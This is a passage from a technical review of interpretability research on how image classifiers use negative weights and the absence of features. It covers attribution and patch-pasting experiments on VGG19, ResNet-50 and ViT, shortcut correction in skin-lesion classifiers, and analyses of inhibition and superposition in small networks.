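| rightward only | 1 | 0.5 |
| both directions | 0 | 1 |
| leftward only | −1 | 0.5 |

The standard tools explained the second output correctly. For the first output, Integrated Gradients on the rightward video and the most activating patch both highlighted rightward motion. Neither showed that leftward motion matters, although its weight is as large as that of rightward motion. The rightward video has no leftward motion to score, and a patch containing leftward motion would not have been the most activating.

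On the video with both motions, non-target attribution for the first output gave the leftward motion negative scores. The patch that activated this output least also showed leftward motion. For the second output, the lowest value of any patch was zero, which is what this network outputs when there is no motion. Hesse and colleagues correctly conclude that nothing in the data suppresses the second output, since both of its weights are positive.

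The test shows that the searches can recover a negative weight in a very favourable case. There are only two features, each has its own channel, and the data include a video with both.

### A classifier that looks for a green pixel

In the second test, a network learned its own weights. Hesse and colleagues generated 20,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, black except for 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red, blue and purple. Half of the images also contained one green pixel, and the network had to identify which ones did. It had two layers with two channels each, a ReLU between them, no biases, and an average over all positions at the end. Training such a small network didn't always succeed, so they trained it five times and kept the best result.

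In the trained network, one channel of the first layer responds to green and the other to red and blue. If g and m are the averages of these two channels over the image, the output for "no green pixel" has the form:

y = c·m − d·g

Here c and d are positive, so the network learned the construction from the previous section, with the red and blue pixels as the positive potential.

Standard attribution for this output highlighted only red and blue pixels, and the most activating patch contained only those colors. An analyst with only these results would conclude that the output detects red and blue, but that doesn't explain how the network tells the classes apart, because both colors occur in both classes. Non-target attribution on an image with a green pixel gave that pixel a negative score, and the least activating patch contained green.

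The modified tools also unexpectedly gave the red and blue pixels negative scores for the output "green pixel", even though those pixels carry no information about the class. The weights confirm this, since the two outputs have the same pattern of weights with opposite signs and somewhat different strengths.

The lack of a bias probably explains this finding. Training applied binary cross-entropy to each output separately, which rewards a negative value when the answer is "no". On an image without green, only the red and blue pixels can make the "green pixel" output negative. Every image contains at least eight of them, so a negative weight on red and blue acts as a negative bias. On this reading, the output does encode the absence of red and blue by the formal definition, but the network uses those colors to set a threshold, and the finding gives little information about what distinguishes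 the classes.

### Additions that change the class

An older method also looks for what is missing from an image. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) took the term "pertinent negative" from medicine, where it means a symptom whose absence helps settle the diagnosis. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever might have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. For a classifier, a pertinent negative is a minimal set of features that would change the predicted class if added to the input.

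The search looks for an addition δ to the original image x that minimizes:

c·max(s_old − s_new, −κ) + β·Σ|δi| + Σδi² + γ·(distance of x + δ from a realistic image)

Here s_old is the score of the original class and s_new is the score of its strongest rival, both computed with δ added. The first term falls as the rival's score rises relative to the original class's, until the rival leads by the margin κ. The next two terms keep δ small and confined to few pixels. The last term measures how badly an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce real images, reproduces the changed image. A large error means that the image looks unrealistic. The constants c, β and γ weight the terms.

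On handwritten digits, the method explains why an image is a 3 by adding a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5, and why an image is a 4 by adding the line that would close it into a 9. Dhurandhar and colleagues report that the additions changed the class every time, but this is guaranteed because the search keeps only additions that change the class.

A pertinent negative shows that a feature's absence matters to the decision, but not that any unit encodes that absence. Suppose the logits are 5 for "4" and 3 for "9". The added line could change the class to "9" either by raising the "9" logit to 6 or by lowering the "4" logit to 2, with the other logit unchanged. The line suppresses the output for "4" only in the second case. The search uses only the difference between the logits, so it treats the two cases alike. Recording each logit before and after the addition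 would distinguish them.

### Why black isn't absence

The method requires knowing what counts as an addition to an image. The digits are white on black, so brightening a black pixel adds content, and black can represent the absence of content. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggested that the most common pixel value could play the same role in colour images. But black can carry meaning in photographs, and Hesse and colleagues object that a network may be relying on the presence of black instead of the absence of a concept.

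Another common colour has the same problem. In a photograph of a dark bird against a bright sky, the most common value belongs to the sky. Moving pixels away from that value would count as adding something, so a white cloud or a white bird could hardly count as an addition. If brightening counts as adding instead, one can "add" to the dark bird until it vanishes into the sky. Several of the same researchers raised this last difficulty a year later in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019), where they stopped defining additions by pixel values.

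They define an addition through attributes such as "smile" or "glasses". A separate function measures how strongly each attribute appears, and a generative model produces the changed image. The search may raise these measurements but is penalized for lowering any of them. This makes sense for photographs of faces, but someone has to supply the list of attributes or another model has to learn it. If the feature that suppresses a class isn't on the list, the method can't identify it.

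Integrated Gradients has a milder version of the same weakness. A pixel that equals the baseline scores zero whatever its effect, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, a black feature that suppresses a class would get no negative score. Minimization searches without a baseline, so it could still find such a feature.

### Swapping patches between images

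*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative amounts to finding a counterfactual explanation, which describes how an input would have to change for the model to decide differently. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) takes the change from a second photograph, so it doesn't have to define what counts as an addition. The method replaces parts of a query image, which the network assigns to one class, with parts of a "distractor" image, which the network assigns to another, until the network's classification of the query changes.

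The swaps take place in the last convolutional layer, which represents the image as a grid of cells. For a network trained on 200 species of birds, the grid is 7 by 7. The method tries replacing each of the query's 49 cells with each of the distractor's 49 cells, for a total of 2,401 trials. It keeps the swap that most raises the probability of the distractor's class, then repeats the search until the predicted class changes. This took an average of 7.4 swaps when the second species was chosen at random, 5.3 when it was a similar species, and 2.67 for handwritten digits.

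A swap removes one thing and adds another in the same step, so it doesn't show which of the two changed the answer. Even when the new content is just black background, an ambiguity remains. Consider two networks that decide whether an image has a green pixel, where g is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't:

| Network | "Green" output | "No green" output | Outputs at g = 1 | Outputs at g = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
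| P | g | 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Q | 0.5 | 1 − g | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 1 |

Network P uses the presence of green as evidence for "green", and network Q uses its absence as evidence for "no green". Both give the same answer on every image. Replacing the green pixel with a black one changes both answers, so this test highlights the same pixel in each network. Non-target attribution distinguishes the networks, because on an image with a green pixel, that pixel's score for the "no green" output is 0 in P and −1 in Q.

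Hesse and colleagues ran the swap method on their trained green-pixel network. It correctly identified the green pixel as the feature that separates the classes. The weights show that the pixel raises one output and lowers the other, but the method did not reveal that it does both.

Later versions have improved the swaps in other ways. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) criticizes swaps between real images for leaving more artifacts than generated images do. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) requires both regions to show the same part, so that a beak replaces a beak. This makes the explanations easier to read, but a swap into an object then always deletes one of its parts, so presence and absence are no easier to separate.

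### Checking by inserting the concept

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that neither search proves that a unit encodes an absence. Gradients in deep networks can vary erratically between nearby inputs, which makes attribution noisy. Some methods designed to reduce this noise still misplace attribution. In the examples in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), three such methods, including the widely used SmoothGrad, spread it from the object into the background.

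Treating a negative score as evidence of an encoded absence also assumes that whatever replaces the feature would have a score near zero. Removing a dog's snout from a photograph, for example, means putting something else in its place. If the replacement suppressed the unit even more than the snout did, removing the snout would lower the activation.

Hesse and colleagues reply that these problems made no meaningful difference in their experiments. To support this, they take an image of a class that seems to rely on the absence of a concept and compute ordinary attribution for that class. They then add the concept to the image and compute the attribution again. Ordinary attribution is enough here because the image now contains the suppressing feature.

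They did this for the motion detector, the green-pixel network and a classifier of skin lesions that they had trained on photographs in which only benign lesions came with a colourful patch. In all three, strongly negative regions appeared after the insertion. For the two trained networks, they also report averages, both for adding the concept in the way they had generated the data and for pasting in an image patch, as they do with ordinary photographs:

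| Network and image | Average output | Average negative attribution |
|---|---|---|
| "No green" output, original image | 0.22 | 0 |
| with green pixel added | −0.11 | 10.44 |
| with patch pasted in | −0.11 | 10.43 |
| "Malignant" output, original image | −0.06 | 926.55 |
| with colourful patch added | −0.73 | 1,469.09 |
| with patch pasted in | −0.98 | 1,501.5 |

In the green-pixel network, adding one green pixel to the black background lowers the output by 0.33. The background is large enough that the pixel can be added without disturbing anything else. That one pixel outweighs the eight to twelve red and blue pixels, which together contribute 0.22.

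The skin-lesion result is less clear. The output drops substantially, which is direct evidence of suppression. But the original photographs, which have no colourful patch, already have 63% as much negative attribution as those with one. Other features of the skin may count against "malignant", or the scores may be noise. The added patch also covers part of the photograph, and without a neutral patch of the same size for comparison, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from covering the skin.

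Generated images may eventually allow cleaner insertions, and Hesse and colleagues suggest them for future work. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, repaint only a chosen region of a photograph. An analyst could repaint a region once with the suspected concept and once with something neutral, then compare the unit's pre-activations for the two versions. However, it is hard to guarantee that the generator changes only the concept. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022) lists the failure to separate the effects of different attributes as a drawback of its method.

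## How much do trained image classifiers rely on absent features?

Pasting a colourful patch onto photographs of skin lesions lowered the "malignant" output, but part of that drop could have come from covering the skin. Hesse and colleagues ran a similar test on ImageNet classifiers and controlled for the effect of covering part of the image. They also tested every channel of a layer, whereas the evidence of inhibition in InceptionV1 came from a few circuits.

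### Pasting patches into ImageNet photographs

For each channel in the final convolutional layer of VGG19 and ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 photographs that activated the channel most. They pasted a 48 by 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each photograph and measured the channel's activation again. They used both random patches and patches that activated the channel least, which they found by minimization. Random patches cover the same area and leave similarly sharp edges, so they show how much of a drop comes from the pasting itself. They also tested 768 units of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that uses GELU instead of ReLU.

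| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Units with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 512 of 512 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 2,036 of 2,048 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | 615 of 768 |

The activations are averages over units and photographs. In VGG19, random patches lowered the average by 10% and the least activating patches lowered it by 68%. In ResNet-50, the drops were 11% and 83%. The effect was less clear in ViT-B/16, because random patches accounted for 0.04 of the total drop of 0.10.

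As a check, Hesse and colleagues also pasted in the patches that activate each channel most, which raised the average to 3.88 in VGG19 and 0.25 in ResNet-50. Compared with random patches, the most activating patches raised the VGG19 average by 1.20, and the least activating ones lowered it by 1.74. The increase and decrease are in about the same proportion in ResNet-50. An analyst who looks only at what activates these channels therefore misses influences that are at least as strong.

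The same experiment tested the logical labels of Mu and Andreas, some of which exclude a concept with NOT. For channels with such a label, Hesse and colleagues pasted in a patch showing the excluded concept. In VGG19, the average was 2.51 with these patches and 2.53 with random patches on the same channels. In ResNet-50, it was 0.15 with both. So the excluded concepts don't suppress the channels more than random content does. This is expected, because the labels record only where a concept and a response don't overlap.

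### Is a significant drop surprising?

Almost any unit could pass the test behind the high counts in the last column. Hesse and colleagues counted a channel as affected if its activation differed significantly between photographs with its least activating patch and photographs with random patches. A search for the least activating patch through all 50,000 validation photographs covers about 7.2 million patches per channel. With so many patches and so many negative weights, it should nearly always find one that lowers the channel's activation.

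A unit could pass the test even without negative weights. Suppose a unit's pre-activation is 2·x1, and random patches contain x1 at an average strength of 0.5. A random patch then adds 1 on average, while the least activating patch contains no x1 and adds nothing. With enough photographs, the difference would be significant, although nothing suppresses the unit.

The size of the drop is better evidence. Channels in the last layer tend to respond to fairly specific things that few random patches contain, so a random patch should be close to neutral for most channels. The least activating patches covered only 4.6% of the photograph but lowered the VGG19 average by 1.74 more than random patches did, which is hard to explain without suppression.

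Minimization selects a patch by its effect when shown alone, but the selected patches also lowered the channel's value when pasted into photographs that strongly excited the channel. However, the test used only patches that the search had selected. If the search finds Leonberger snouts, for example, and the channel encodes their absence, then other Leonberger snouts should lower its activation too. Pasting in snouts from photographs outside the search would test this.

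### Which value fell?

A single score per photograph has to combine a channel's values at all positions. The published results for other patch sizes suggest that the score is an average over positions, taken before the ReLU:

| Patch width | Share of image covered | VGG19, random | VGG19, least activating | Difference in VGG19 | Difference in ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 2.0% | 2.84 | 2.14 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
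| 48 pixels | 4.6% | 2.68 | 0.94 | 1.74 | 0.13 |
| 64 pixels | 8.2% | 2.41 | −0.38 | 2.79 | 0.23 |

If the score were the channel's highest value in the photograph, a negative score would mean that a patch in one corner had pushed every position below zero. The difference between random and least activating patches also grows almost in proportion to the area they cover, and it hardly depends on how strongly the photograph activates the channel. When Hesse and colleagues used the top 50 photographs instead of the top 100, the VGG19 average without a patch was 3.72, and with the top 200 it was 2.25. The difference between the two kinds of patch was 1.73 in both cases.

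The least activating patch therefore seems to subtract a fixed amount, whatever the rest of the photograph shows. The simplest explanation is that it produces very low values in its own corner and leaves the other positions mostly unchanged. That would satisfy the definition of an encoded absence if activation means the average pre-activation, but the effect on later layers could be much smaller. For example, a channel with ten positions, one at 20 and nine at 0, has an average of 2. If a patch lowers one of the zeros to −15, the average drops to 0.5. The ReLU then turns the −15 into 0, so the average after the ReLU is 2 with or without the patch.

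This explanation is an inference from the averages. Measuring each position separately, before and after the ReLU, would show whether a patch in the corner weakens the response to a dog in the middle. No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment since Hesse and colleagues released it in March 2026.

The ResNet-50 values need a further caution, because they come from a convolutional layer that does not lead directly into ReLU. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, a standard implementation of the network, shows what happens after the last convolution of each block. The code rescales and shifts the result (batch normalization), adds the block's own input to it through a skip connection, and only then applies the ReLU:

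output = max(0, normalized convolution + block input)

A convolution value of zero is therefore not the unit's threshold. With a normalized value of −1 and a block input of 3, the unit is active and outputs 2, while with a normalized value of 1 and an input of 0, it outputs only 1. The drop from 0.18 to 0.03 shows that the patches lower the last convolution's contribution, but not how many units became inactive or how close units came to becoming inactive. In VGG19, the ReLU directly follows the final convolution, so zero is the threshold at each position, though not for an average over positions.

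### Do the predictions change?

Hesse and colleagues also tested whether suppression changes the network's answers. For every validation photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they multiplied each penultimate-layer channel's value by its gradient to find the channel that mattered most for the answer. They then pasted that channel's eight least activating patches along the photograph's borders. The network's answer changed for 84% of the photographs, compared with 8% when they pasted eight random patches in the same places.

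Suppression is only one possible reason, because the patches also show things that the network recognises. Suppose unit A supports "Border Collie", unit B supports "Leonberger", and the higher of the two determines the answer. A photograph of a Border Collie gives A a value of 5 and B a value of 1. Pasting in pieces of Leonbergers might lower A to 4 and raise B to 6:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Answer |
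|---|---|---|---|
| original photograph | 5 | 1 | Border Collie |
| with patches | 4 | 6 | Leonberger |
| with patches, but no unit may rise | 4 | 1 | Border Collie |

The answer changes because the photograph now contains a lot of Leonberger, and it would have changed even if A had stayed at 5.

To isolate suppression, Hesse and colleagues repeated the test without letting any unit's activation rise above its value on the original photograph, so only falling activations could change the answer. The least activating patches changed 8.2% of the answers and random patches changed 3.5%. Random patches also lower activations by covering parts of the photograph, so suppression adds the difference, 4.7 percentage points. Without the restriction, the difference is 76 points.

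Suppression may account for more than 6% of the changed answers, because the restricted test misses some of its effects. The test leaves out any photographs in which the answer changes only when one unit falls and another rises. It also blocks an indirect form of suppression, in which a patch silences a unit that was inhibiting a rival class's unit, allowing the rival's unit to rise. Hesse and colleagues add that their estimate is conservative because they chose the patches for a single channel, and that patches chosen for several channels would probably have a larger effect. A companion test could let units rise but not fall. If the least activating patches still changed about 84% of the answers, suppression would be adding little.

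Even a low rate would not establish how much the network depends on its negative weights in ordinary use. Few photographs of Border Collies contain a Leonberger, so a negative weight from Leonberger features to "Border Collie" has most of its effect on photographs of Leonbergers, where it prevents the network from classifying them as Border Collies. One could measure this dependence by removing the negative contributions and counting how many Leonbergers the network then calls Border Collies.

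Research on the signs of weights provides some related evidence. In *Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models*, Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce measured how closely artificial networks follow Dale's law, a rule from neuroscience that each neuron either only excites or only inhibits the neurons it connects to. Among networks trained on ImageNet, those whose output layer followed the rule more closely tended to be more accurate. This suggests that the arrangement of signs matters for performance, but it is a correlation between networks, and a layer can follow the rule with mostly positive or mostly negative weights.

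### Suppression by related breeds

If the negative weights mainly prevent confusion between classes, the features that suppress a unit should come from classes that resemble its own. Hesse and colleagues looked for this in ResNet-50. For each class, they used Integrated Gradients to score how much each channel in the last convolutional layer contributed to the class's output, averaged over the validation photographs of that class. They ignored negative scores and called a channel important if it had at least 5% of the total. For important channels, they compared the image patches from that class that activated the channel most with the patches from the whole validation set that activated it least.

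They report a recurring pattern in which channels that respond to features of one class are suppressed by features of closely related classes. In one of their three published examples, the channel matters for Border Collies, and the patches that activate it least show Leonbergers. They suggest that this helps when the evidence is incomplete. For example, if part of a Border Collie's snout is hidden, the network can still assign the breed a fairly high probability as long as the image shows nothing typical of a Leonberger.

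The way classifiers learn is a plausible reason for this. In standard training, the gradient on a wrong class's output equals the probability the network gives that class. If the network gives a photograph of a Leonberger a 20% probability of being a Border Collie, training pushes the "Border Collie" output down 200 times as hard as it does for a photograph of a car that the network gives a 0.1% probability of being one. Cars rarely look like Border Collies, so the network has little need for negative weights from wheels to the "Border Collie" output.

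The evidence is suggestive but depends on hand-picked image patches. For each channel, Hesse and colleagues found the eight least activating patches, then chose three that showed the same kind of thing. They acknowledge that this can make a channel appear to have a single meaning. For two of the three examples, they also publish all eight patches, which show several different concepts, so related classes are only part of what suppresses these channels.

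Hesse and colleagues argue that the pattern is unlikely to arise by chance because ImageNet has so many classes. This is less convincing for dogs than for other animals, since about 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds. If eight patches were picked at random, each with a 12% chance of coming from a dog photograph, at least three would come from dogs about 6% of the time. Among many dog channels, a few would show this pattern by chance. The same coincidence would be much rarer for a smaller group such as monkeys.

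They also had ResNet-50 classify the least activating patches in isolation. In each of the three examples, it assigned at least one patch to a related class: "German shepherd", "squirrel monkey" and "eft", a young newt. This shows that the network detects more than noise in those patches. But one patch per channel is weak evidence, and a count over all important channels would be more informative. The photographs already have class labels, so one could compute how often a channel's least activating patches come from related classes and compare that with the rate for random patches.

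### When a missing patch becomes a shortcut

The ImageNet experiments leave it uncertain how much a network's answers depend on absent features. Hesse and colleagues get a clearer answer by adding a feature whose absence identifies the class. They use photographs from ISIC, a public collection of skin lesion images in which colourful patches often appear next to benign lesions. They made this bias complete by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. The training set had 1,168 images, half benign and half malignant.

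A network can use such a patch in two ways. It can treat the presence of a patch as evidence for "benign" or the absence of one as evidence for "malignant". A simple version of a network that does both has these outputs, where p is 1 if there is a patch and 0 if there isn't:

benign output = 3·p

malignant output = 2 − 3·p

An existing remedy adds a penalty to the training loss for using the patch. For each image, it computes an attribution map A(t) for the output of the correct class t and penalizes scores inside the patch:

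loss = BCE + 2λ · |A(t)·P| / (|P| + 0.00001)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss. The mask P is 1 on the patch and a 10-pixel margin around it, and 0 elsewhere. The bars denote a sum of absolute values, so the fraction is roughly the average size of the scores in the patch. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The small constant prevents division by zero when an image has no patch.

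Only benign images have patches during training, so this penalty affects only the benign output. In the simple network, it would push the 3 in the benign output towards zero. A malignant lesion with a patch would then have a benign output of 0 and a malignant output of −1, so the network would still classify it as benign.

Hesse and colleagues therefore add the same penalty for the other class, t′:

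loss = BCE + λ · (|A(t)·P| + |A(t′)·P|) / (|P| + 0.00001)

The new term is non-target attribution, because it scores the malignant output on benign images. The factor of 2 in the first formula gives both versions the same overall weight. They trained each kind of network five times and tested it on images with the training bias, on images without patches, and on images with the bias inverted, where only malignant lesions have patches. Average accuracies were:

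| Training | Training bias | No patches | Inverted bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| penalty for presence | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| penalty for presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The uncorrected network relies almost entirely on the patch. Without patches, it classifies nearly every image as malignant and is correct about half the time. Penalizing only the benign output helps a great deal, but penalizing both outputs helps more, especially when the bias is inverted. This is good evidence that the network had used the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy, and that correcting only for the patch's presence does not address this.

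A network trained on data without the planted bias also reached 0.81 on images without patches, and Hesse and colleagues conclude from this that their correction removes the bias. The results for each class don't support that:

| Training | Benign with patch | Benign without patch | Malignant without patch | Malignant with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
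| penalty for presence | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| penalty for presence and absence | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

Even with both penalties, adding a patch to malignant lesions lowers accuracy from 0.88 to 0.43. Some of this drop may come from the patch covering the lesion. Hesse and colleagues don't report how well the network trained without the bias classifies malignant images with patches, so we can't tell how much. On images without patches, that network recognises 84% of benign and 77% of malignant lesions, while the corrected network recognises 74% and 88%. The averages are about the same, but the corrected network still leans towards "malignant" when there is no patch.

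They also chose the strength λ that worked best on unbiased data, which someone correcting a real classifier may not have. Both corrections had this advantage, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

The benefit of the second penalty depends on the setting. When only half of the training images followed the bias, both corrections reached an accuracy of 0.83 on images without patches, barely above the uncorrected network's 0.82. With the bias inverted, accuracy was 0.41 with no correction, 0.46 with the penalty for presence and 0.64 with both penalties. A ViT-B/16 trained with the full bias gained less from the second penalty, which raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.74 without patches and from 0.56 to 0.60 with the bias inverted.

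Real skin-lesion classifiers can learn similar shortcuts. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) studied a VGG16-based classifier trained on photographs, some of which contained colour calibration charts. According to the editorial *Special Issue on “Advances in Skin Lesion Image Analysis Using Machine Learning Approaches”*, the charts made the classifier's predictions unreliable, and inserting charts into all the images largely removed the shortcut. This approach needs no attribution maps. If every training image has a chart, the network can't use a chart's presence or absence to distinguish benign from malignant lesions during training. Hesse and colleagues did not compare their penalties with this approach.

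## Do the inputs that suppress a unit most explain its negative weights?

Hesse and colleagues found the features that suppress a unit by searching for the inputs that give it the lowest pre-activations. Two years earlier, Hamblin and colleagues had argued that such inputs are a poor guide to what a unit's negative weights do.

### Why large negative values are no use to a network

In the example unit from the first section, z = 2·x1 − 3·x2 − 1, changing the input from (0, 0) to (0, 1) lowers the pre-activation from −1 to −4, but later layers receive zero in both cases. Hamblin and colleagues conclude that networks don't learn negative weights in order to produce large negative values.

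The way networks learn supports this. An inactive unit passes no gradient to its weights, and a weight also gets no gradient when its input is zero. Training therefore adjusts the weight on x2 only when x2 is present and the unit is still active, as at (2, 0.5), where the pre-activation is 1.5. With a bias of −1, the unit is active only if x1 is present too, so training on the input (0, 1) doesn't change the weight.

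Even so, (0, 1) identifies the right feature, x2. The weight on x2 must be −3 or lower to keep the unit silent at (2, 1), and a weight of −3 also gives the pre-activation of −4 at (0, 1). Minimizing the pre-activation misleads when a unit has several negative weights and the most negative one never affects its output. Suppose the unit also has a weight of −5 on a third input, x3, which never occurs together with x1. At a strength of 1, x3 alone gives a pre-activation of −6, lower than x2 alone. Yet setting the weight on x3 to zero wouldn't change the unit's output on any image in the data. An analyst who looked for the lowest pre-activation would name x3 and could overlook x2.

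### Can people guess what suppresses a feature?

Hamblin and colleagues also object that the least activating images often look unrelated to the most activating ones. In the first layer of InceptionV1, the two sets are roughly the same pictures with their colours reversed, so that orange above black becomes black above orange. This is expected because the first layer takes a weighted sum of pixel values, and if the values are measured from a middle grey, reversing a pattern reverses the sign of its sum. Later layers receive only ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so they have no reversed patterns to respond to. Some other feature must suppress a late unit, and it need not look like the opposite of what activates the unit.

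They tested this with 48 online participants and 15 features from each of three InceptionV1 layers (the first convolution, a middle layer and a late layer). The features were directions across several channels, found by clustering each layer's activations. Klindt and colleagues had reported that people find such directions especially easy to interpret.

In each trial, a participant saw six image crops that strongly activated a feature, and then nine new crops. The nine included the feature's most activating crop and its least activating one. The other seven affected the feature only modestly but strongly activated the layer as a whole, so that they too would show clear objects. The participant had to pick the most activating crop and then the least activating one, and saw the right answers afterward. Random guessing would be right about one time in nine for the first choice and one in eight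 for the second.

People recognised the new most activating crop well in all three layers. They were significantly better at finding the least activating crop in the first layer than in the other two (p ≈ 0.00001).

The experiment shows that people can't easily predict a late feature's least activating image from its most activating ones, but the least activating images could still share a theme. If fire engines suppressed a channel for Border Collies, for example, nobody would guess it from pictures of dogs. Showing participants six least activating crops and asking them to identify a seventh would test for such a theme. The features were also combinations of channels, with no ReLU of their own, so the result may not fully apply to single units.

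### Images that excite and suppress a unit at once

Hamblin and colleagues propose studying images on which the negative weights prevent the unit from firing. To find them, they split the unit's pre-activation into contributions from the units of an earlier layer:

contribution of an earlier unit = (rate at which z changes with its output) × (its output)

E+ is the sum of the positive contributions, and E− is the total size of the negative ones. For the example unit, the contributions are 2·x1 and −3·x2:

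| Input (x1, x2) | E+ | E− | Pre-activation | Output | Output if x2 had no weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The negative weight changes the output only at (2, 1), a "maximally tense" input. Excitation exceeds inhibition there by 1, but the bias of −1 cancels the difference, so the unit outputs 0. Without the bias, it would output 1.

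To find tense images for a real unit, they look at photographs whose pre-activation lies between zero and half a standard deviation below zero. (The printed rule omits the minus sign, so no value can satisfy it as written.) From these, they take the ten with the largest E+ + E−. Because the pre-activation is close to zero, E+ and E− are nearly equal unless the bias is large, so a large total means both are large.

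The method assumes that the contributions add up to roughly the unit's value. From one layer to the next, they add up exactly except for the bias, but over several layers the sum is approximate. Hamblin and colleagues checked it for 20 class outputs in several networks, using all the ImageNet validation images. The summed contributions correlated almost perfectly with the outputs when computed at most layers, but much less well at the pixels and the earliest layers. Batch normalization also weakened the correlation considerably. Correlation ignores constant differences, so this check can't measure how much a fixed bias matters, although a bias of 1 is enough to determine the result at (2, 1).

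### What tension looks like in a curve detector

Hamblin and colleagues' main example is unit 3b:379, the curve detector that Cammarata and colleagues had studied. They plotted E+ against E− for the centre of the unit's map on each validation image. Images where both were near zero showed patches of even colour. The images with the highest pre-activations and those with the lowest showed curves at opposing orientations, as the earlier study had found.

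The images with large values of both excitation and inhibition were of two kinds. Some had an exciting curve in the usual place and an inhibiting curve elsewhere, which is easy to understand. In others, excitation and inhibition came from different channels at the same spot. A heatmap can't explain these images, because it highlights the same region for both.

To separate the two influences, they make one picture of what excites the unit in a given photograph and another of what inhibits it. Let T be the list of positive contributions, or of the sizes of the negative ones, and let f be the earlier layer's activations on the picture under construction. An optimizer changes the picture to raise:

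score = (f·T)^(p+1) / (|f|·|T|)^p

The score is the dot product of f and T multiplied by a power of the cosine of the angle between them. Very strong activations can give a high dot product even when their direction is somewhat different, while the cosine can be high even when the activations are very faint. The combined score favours pictures whose activations are both strong and in the right direction. The optimizer can start from noise or from the photograph itself. If it starts from the photograph, it exaggerates the parts of the photograph that matter.

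As a check, they made such pictures for 20 units in each of five layers. The exciting pictures raised the units' values and the inhibiting ones lowered them. They did not test whether people can interpret the pairs.

They also built an "attribution atlas" to show all the ways images excite or inhibit a single unit. From 100,000 training images, they kept the 10,000 with the largest contributions. They placed images with similar lists of contributions close together on a map, divided the map into a grid, averaged the contributions in each cell, and made one picture from each average.

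Minimization suggests that coarse, slowly varying patterns inhibit unit 3b:9. In the atlas, when such patterns occur alongside something that excites the unit, inhibition keeps the response moderate. The negative weights can therefore also limit a response without silencing the unit.

### When inhibition comes from interference

Large opposing contributions can also arise from superposition, when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a network has room for only one number and must store two unrelated features, f1 and f2. It can store f1 − f2. An output unit for f1 then has weights of (1, −1) on the two features, and an output unit for f2 has the reverse:

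| Features present | Stored value | Output for f1 | Output for f2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f2 only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only f2 is present, the unit for f1 gets a false signal of −1, which the ReLU removes. When both features are present, they cancel, and neither unit fires. In terms of the two features, the unit for f1 then has an E+ of 1 and an E− of 1, so the input is perfectly tense. But inhibition here hides a feature that is present, whereas at (2, 1) it could be preventing a mistake. The network loses little if the two features rarely occur together.

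Minimization has the same problem. The least activating input for the f1 unit is f2, which is unrelated to f1 except that they share a dimension. If late layers store many features this way, a unit's most and least activating images would look arbitrarily paired, as Hamblin and colleagues observed.

Tension can even come from a single unrelated feature. Suppose a unit has weights of 1 and −1 on two earlier units, and an unrelated feature activates both of them at a strength of 1. The contributions are 1 and −1, and the unit does not activate. An analyst who studied an image of that feature to learn what the unit detects would be looking at irrelevant content.

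Hamblin and colleagues demonstrated this by repeating an experiment by Elhage and colleagues, in which small networks learn to compute the absolute value of each of several inputs. Each input needs two hidden ReLU units, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so six inputs need twelve. They trained networks with 12, 10, 8 and 6 hidden units on data in which each input was zero 99% of the time. They then set one input at a time to 1 or −1 and computed E+ and E− for every output.

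With twelve hidden units, each input excited its own output and contributed nothing to the other five. With fewer hidden units, it also excited and inhibited the other outputs, and these contributions grew as the hidden layer shrank. E+ exceeded E− only for the correct output, so the networks still gave good answers when one input was active. Their errors grew as more inputs were active at once.

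### Negative weights that even an uncompressed network needs

Some functions require inhibition however many units are available. XOR, "one or the other but not both", is the example that Hamblin and colleagues use for a second set of small networks. One way to compute it is:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = max(0, h1 − 2·h2)

When both inputs are 1, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1. The output unit gets 2 from h1 and −2 from h2, so it stays inactive. Without the negative weight, it would wrongly activate. The method is meant to find this kind of inhibition. In the networks with enough hidden units, such opposing contributions appeared only where computing XOR required them, but in compressed networks they also appeared for unrelated outputs.

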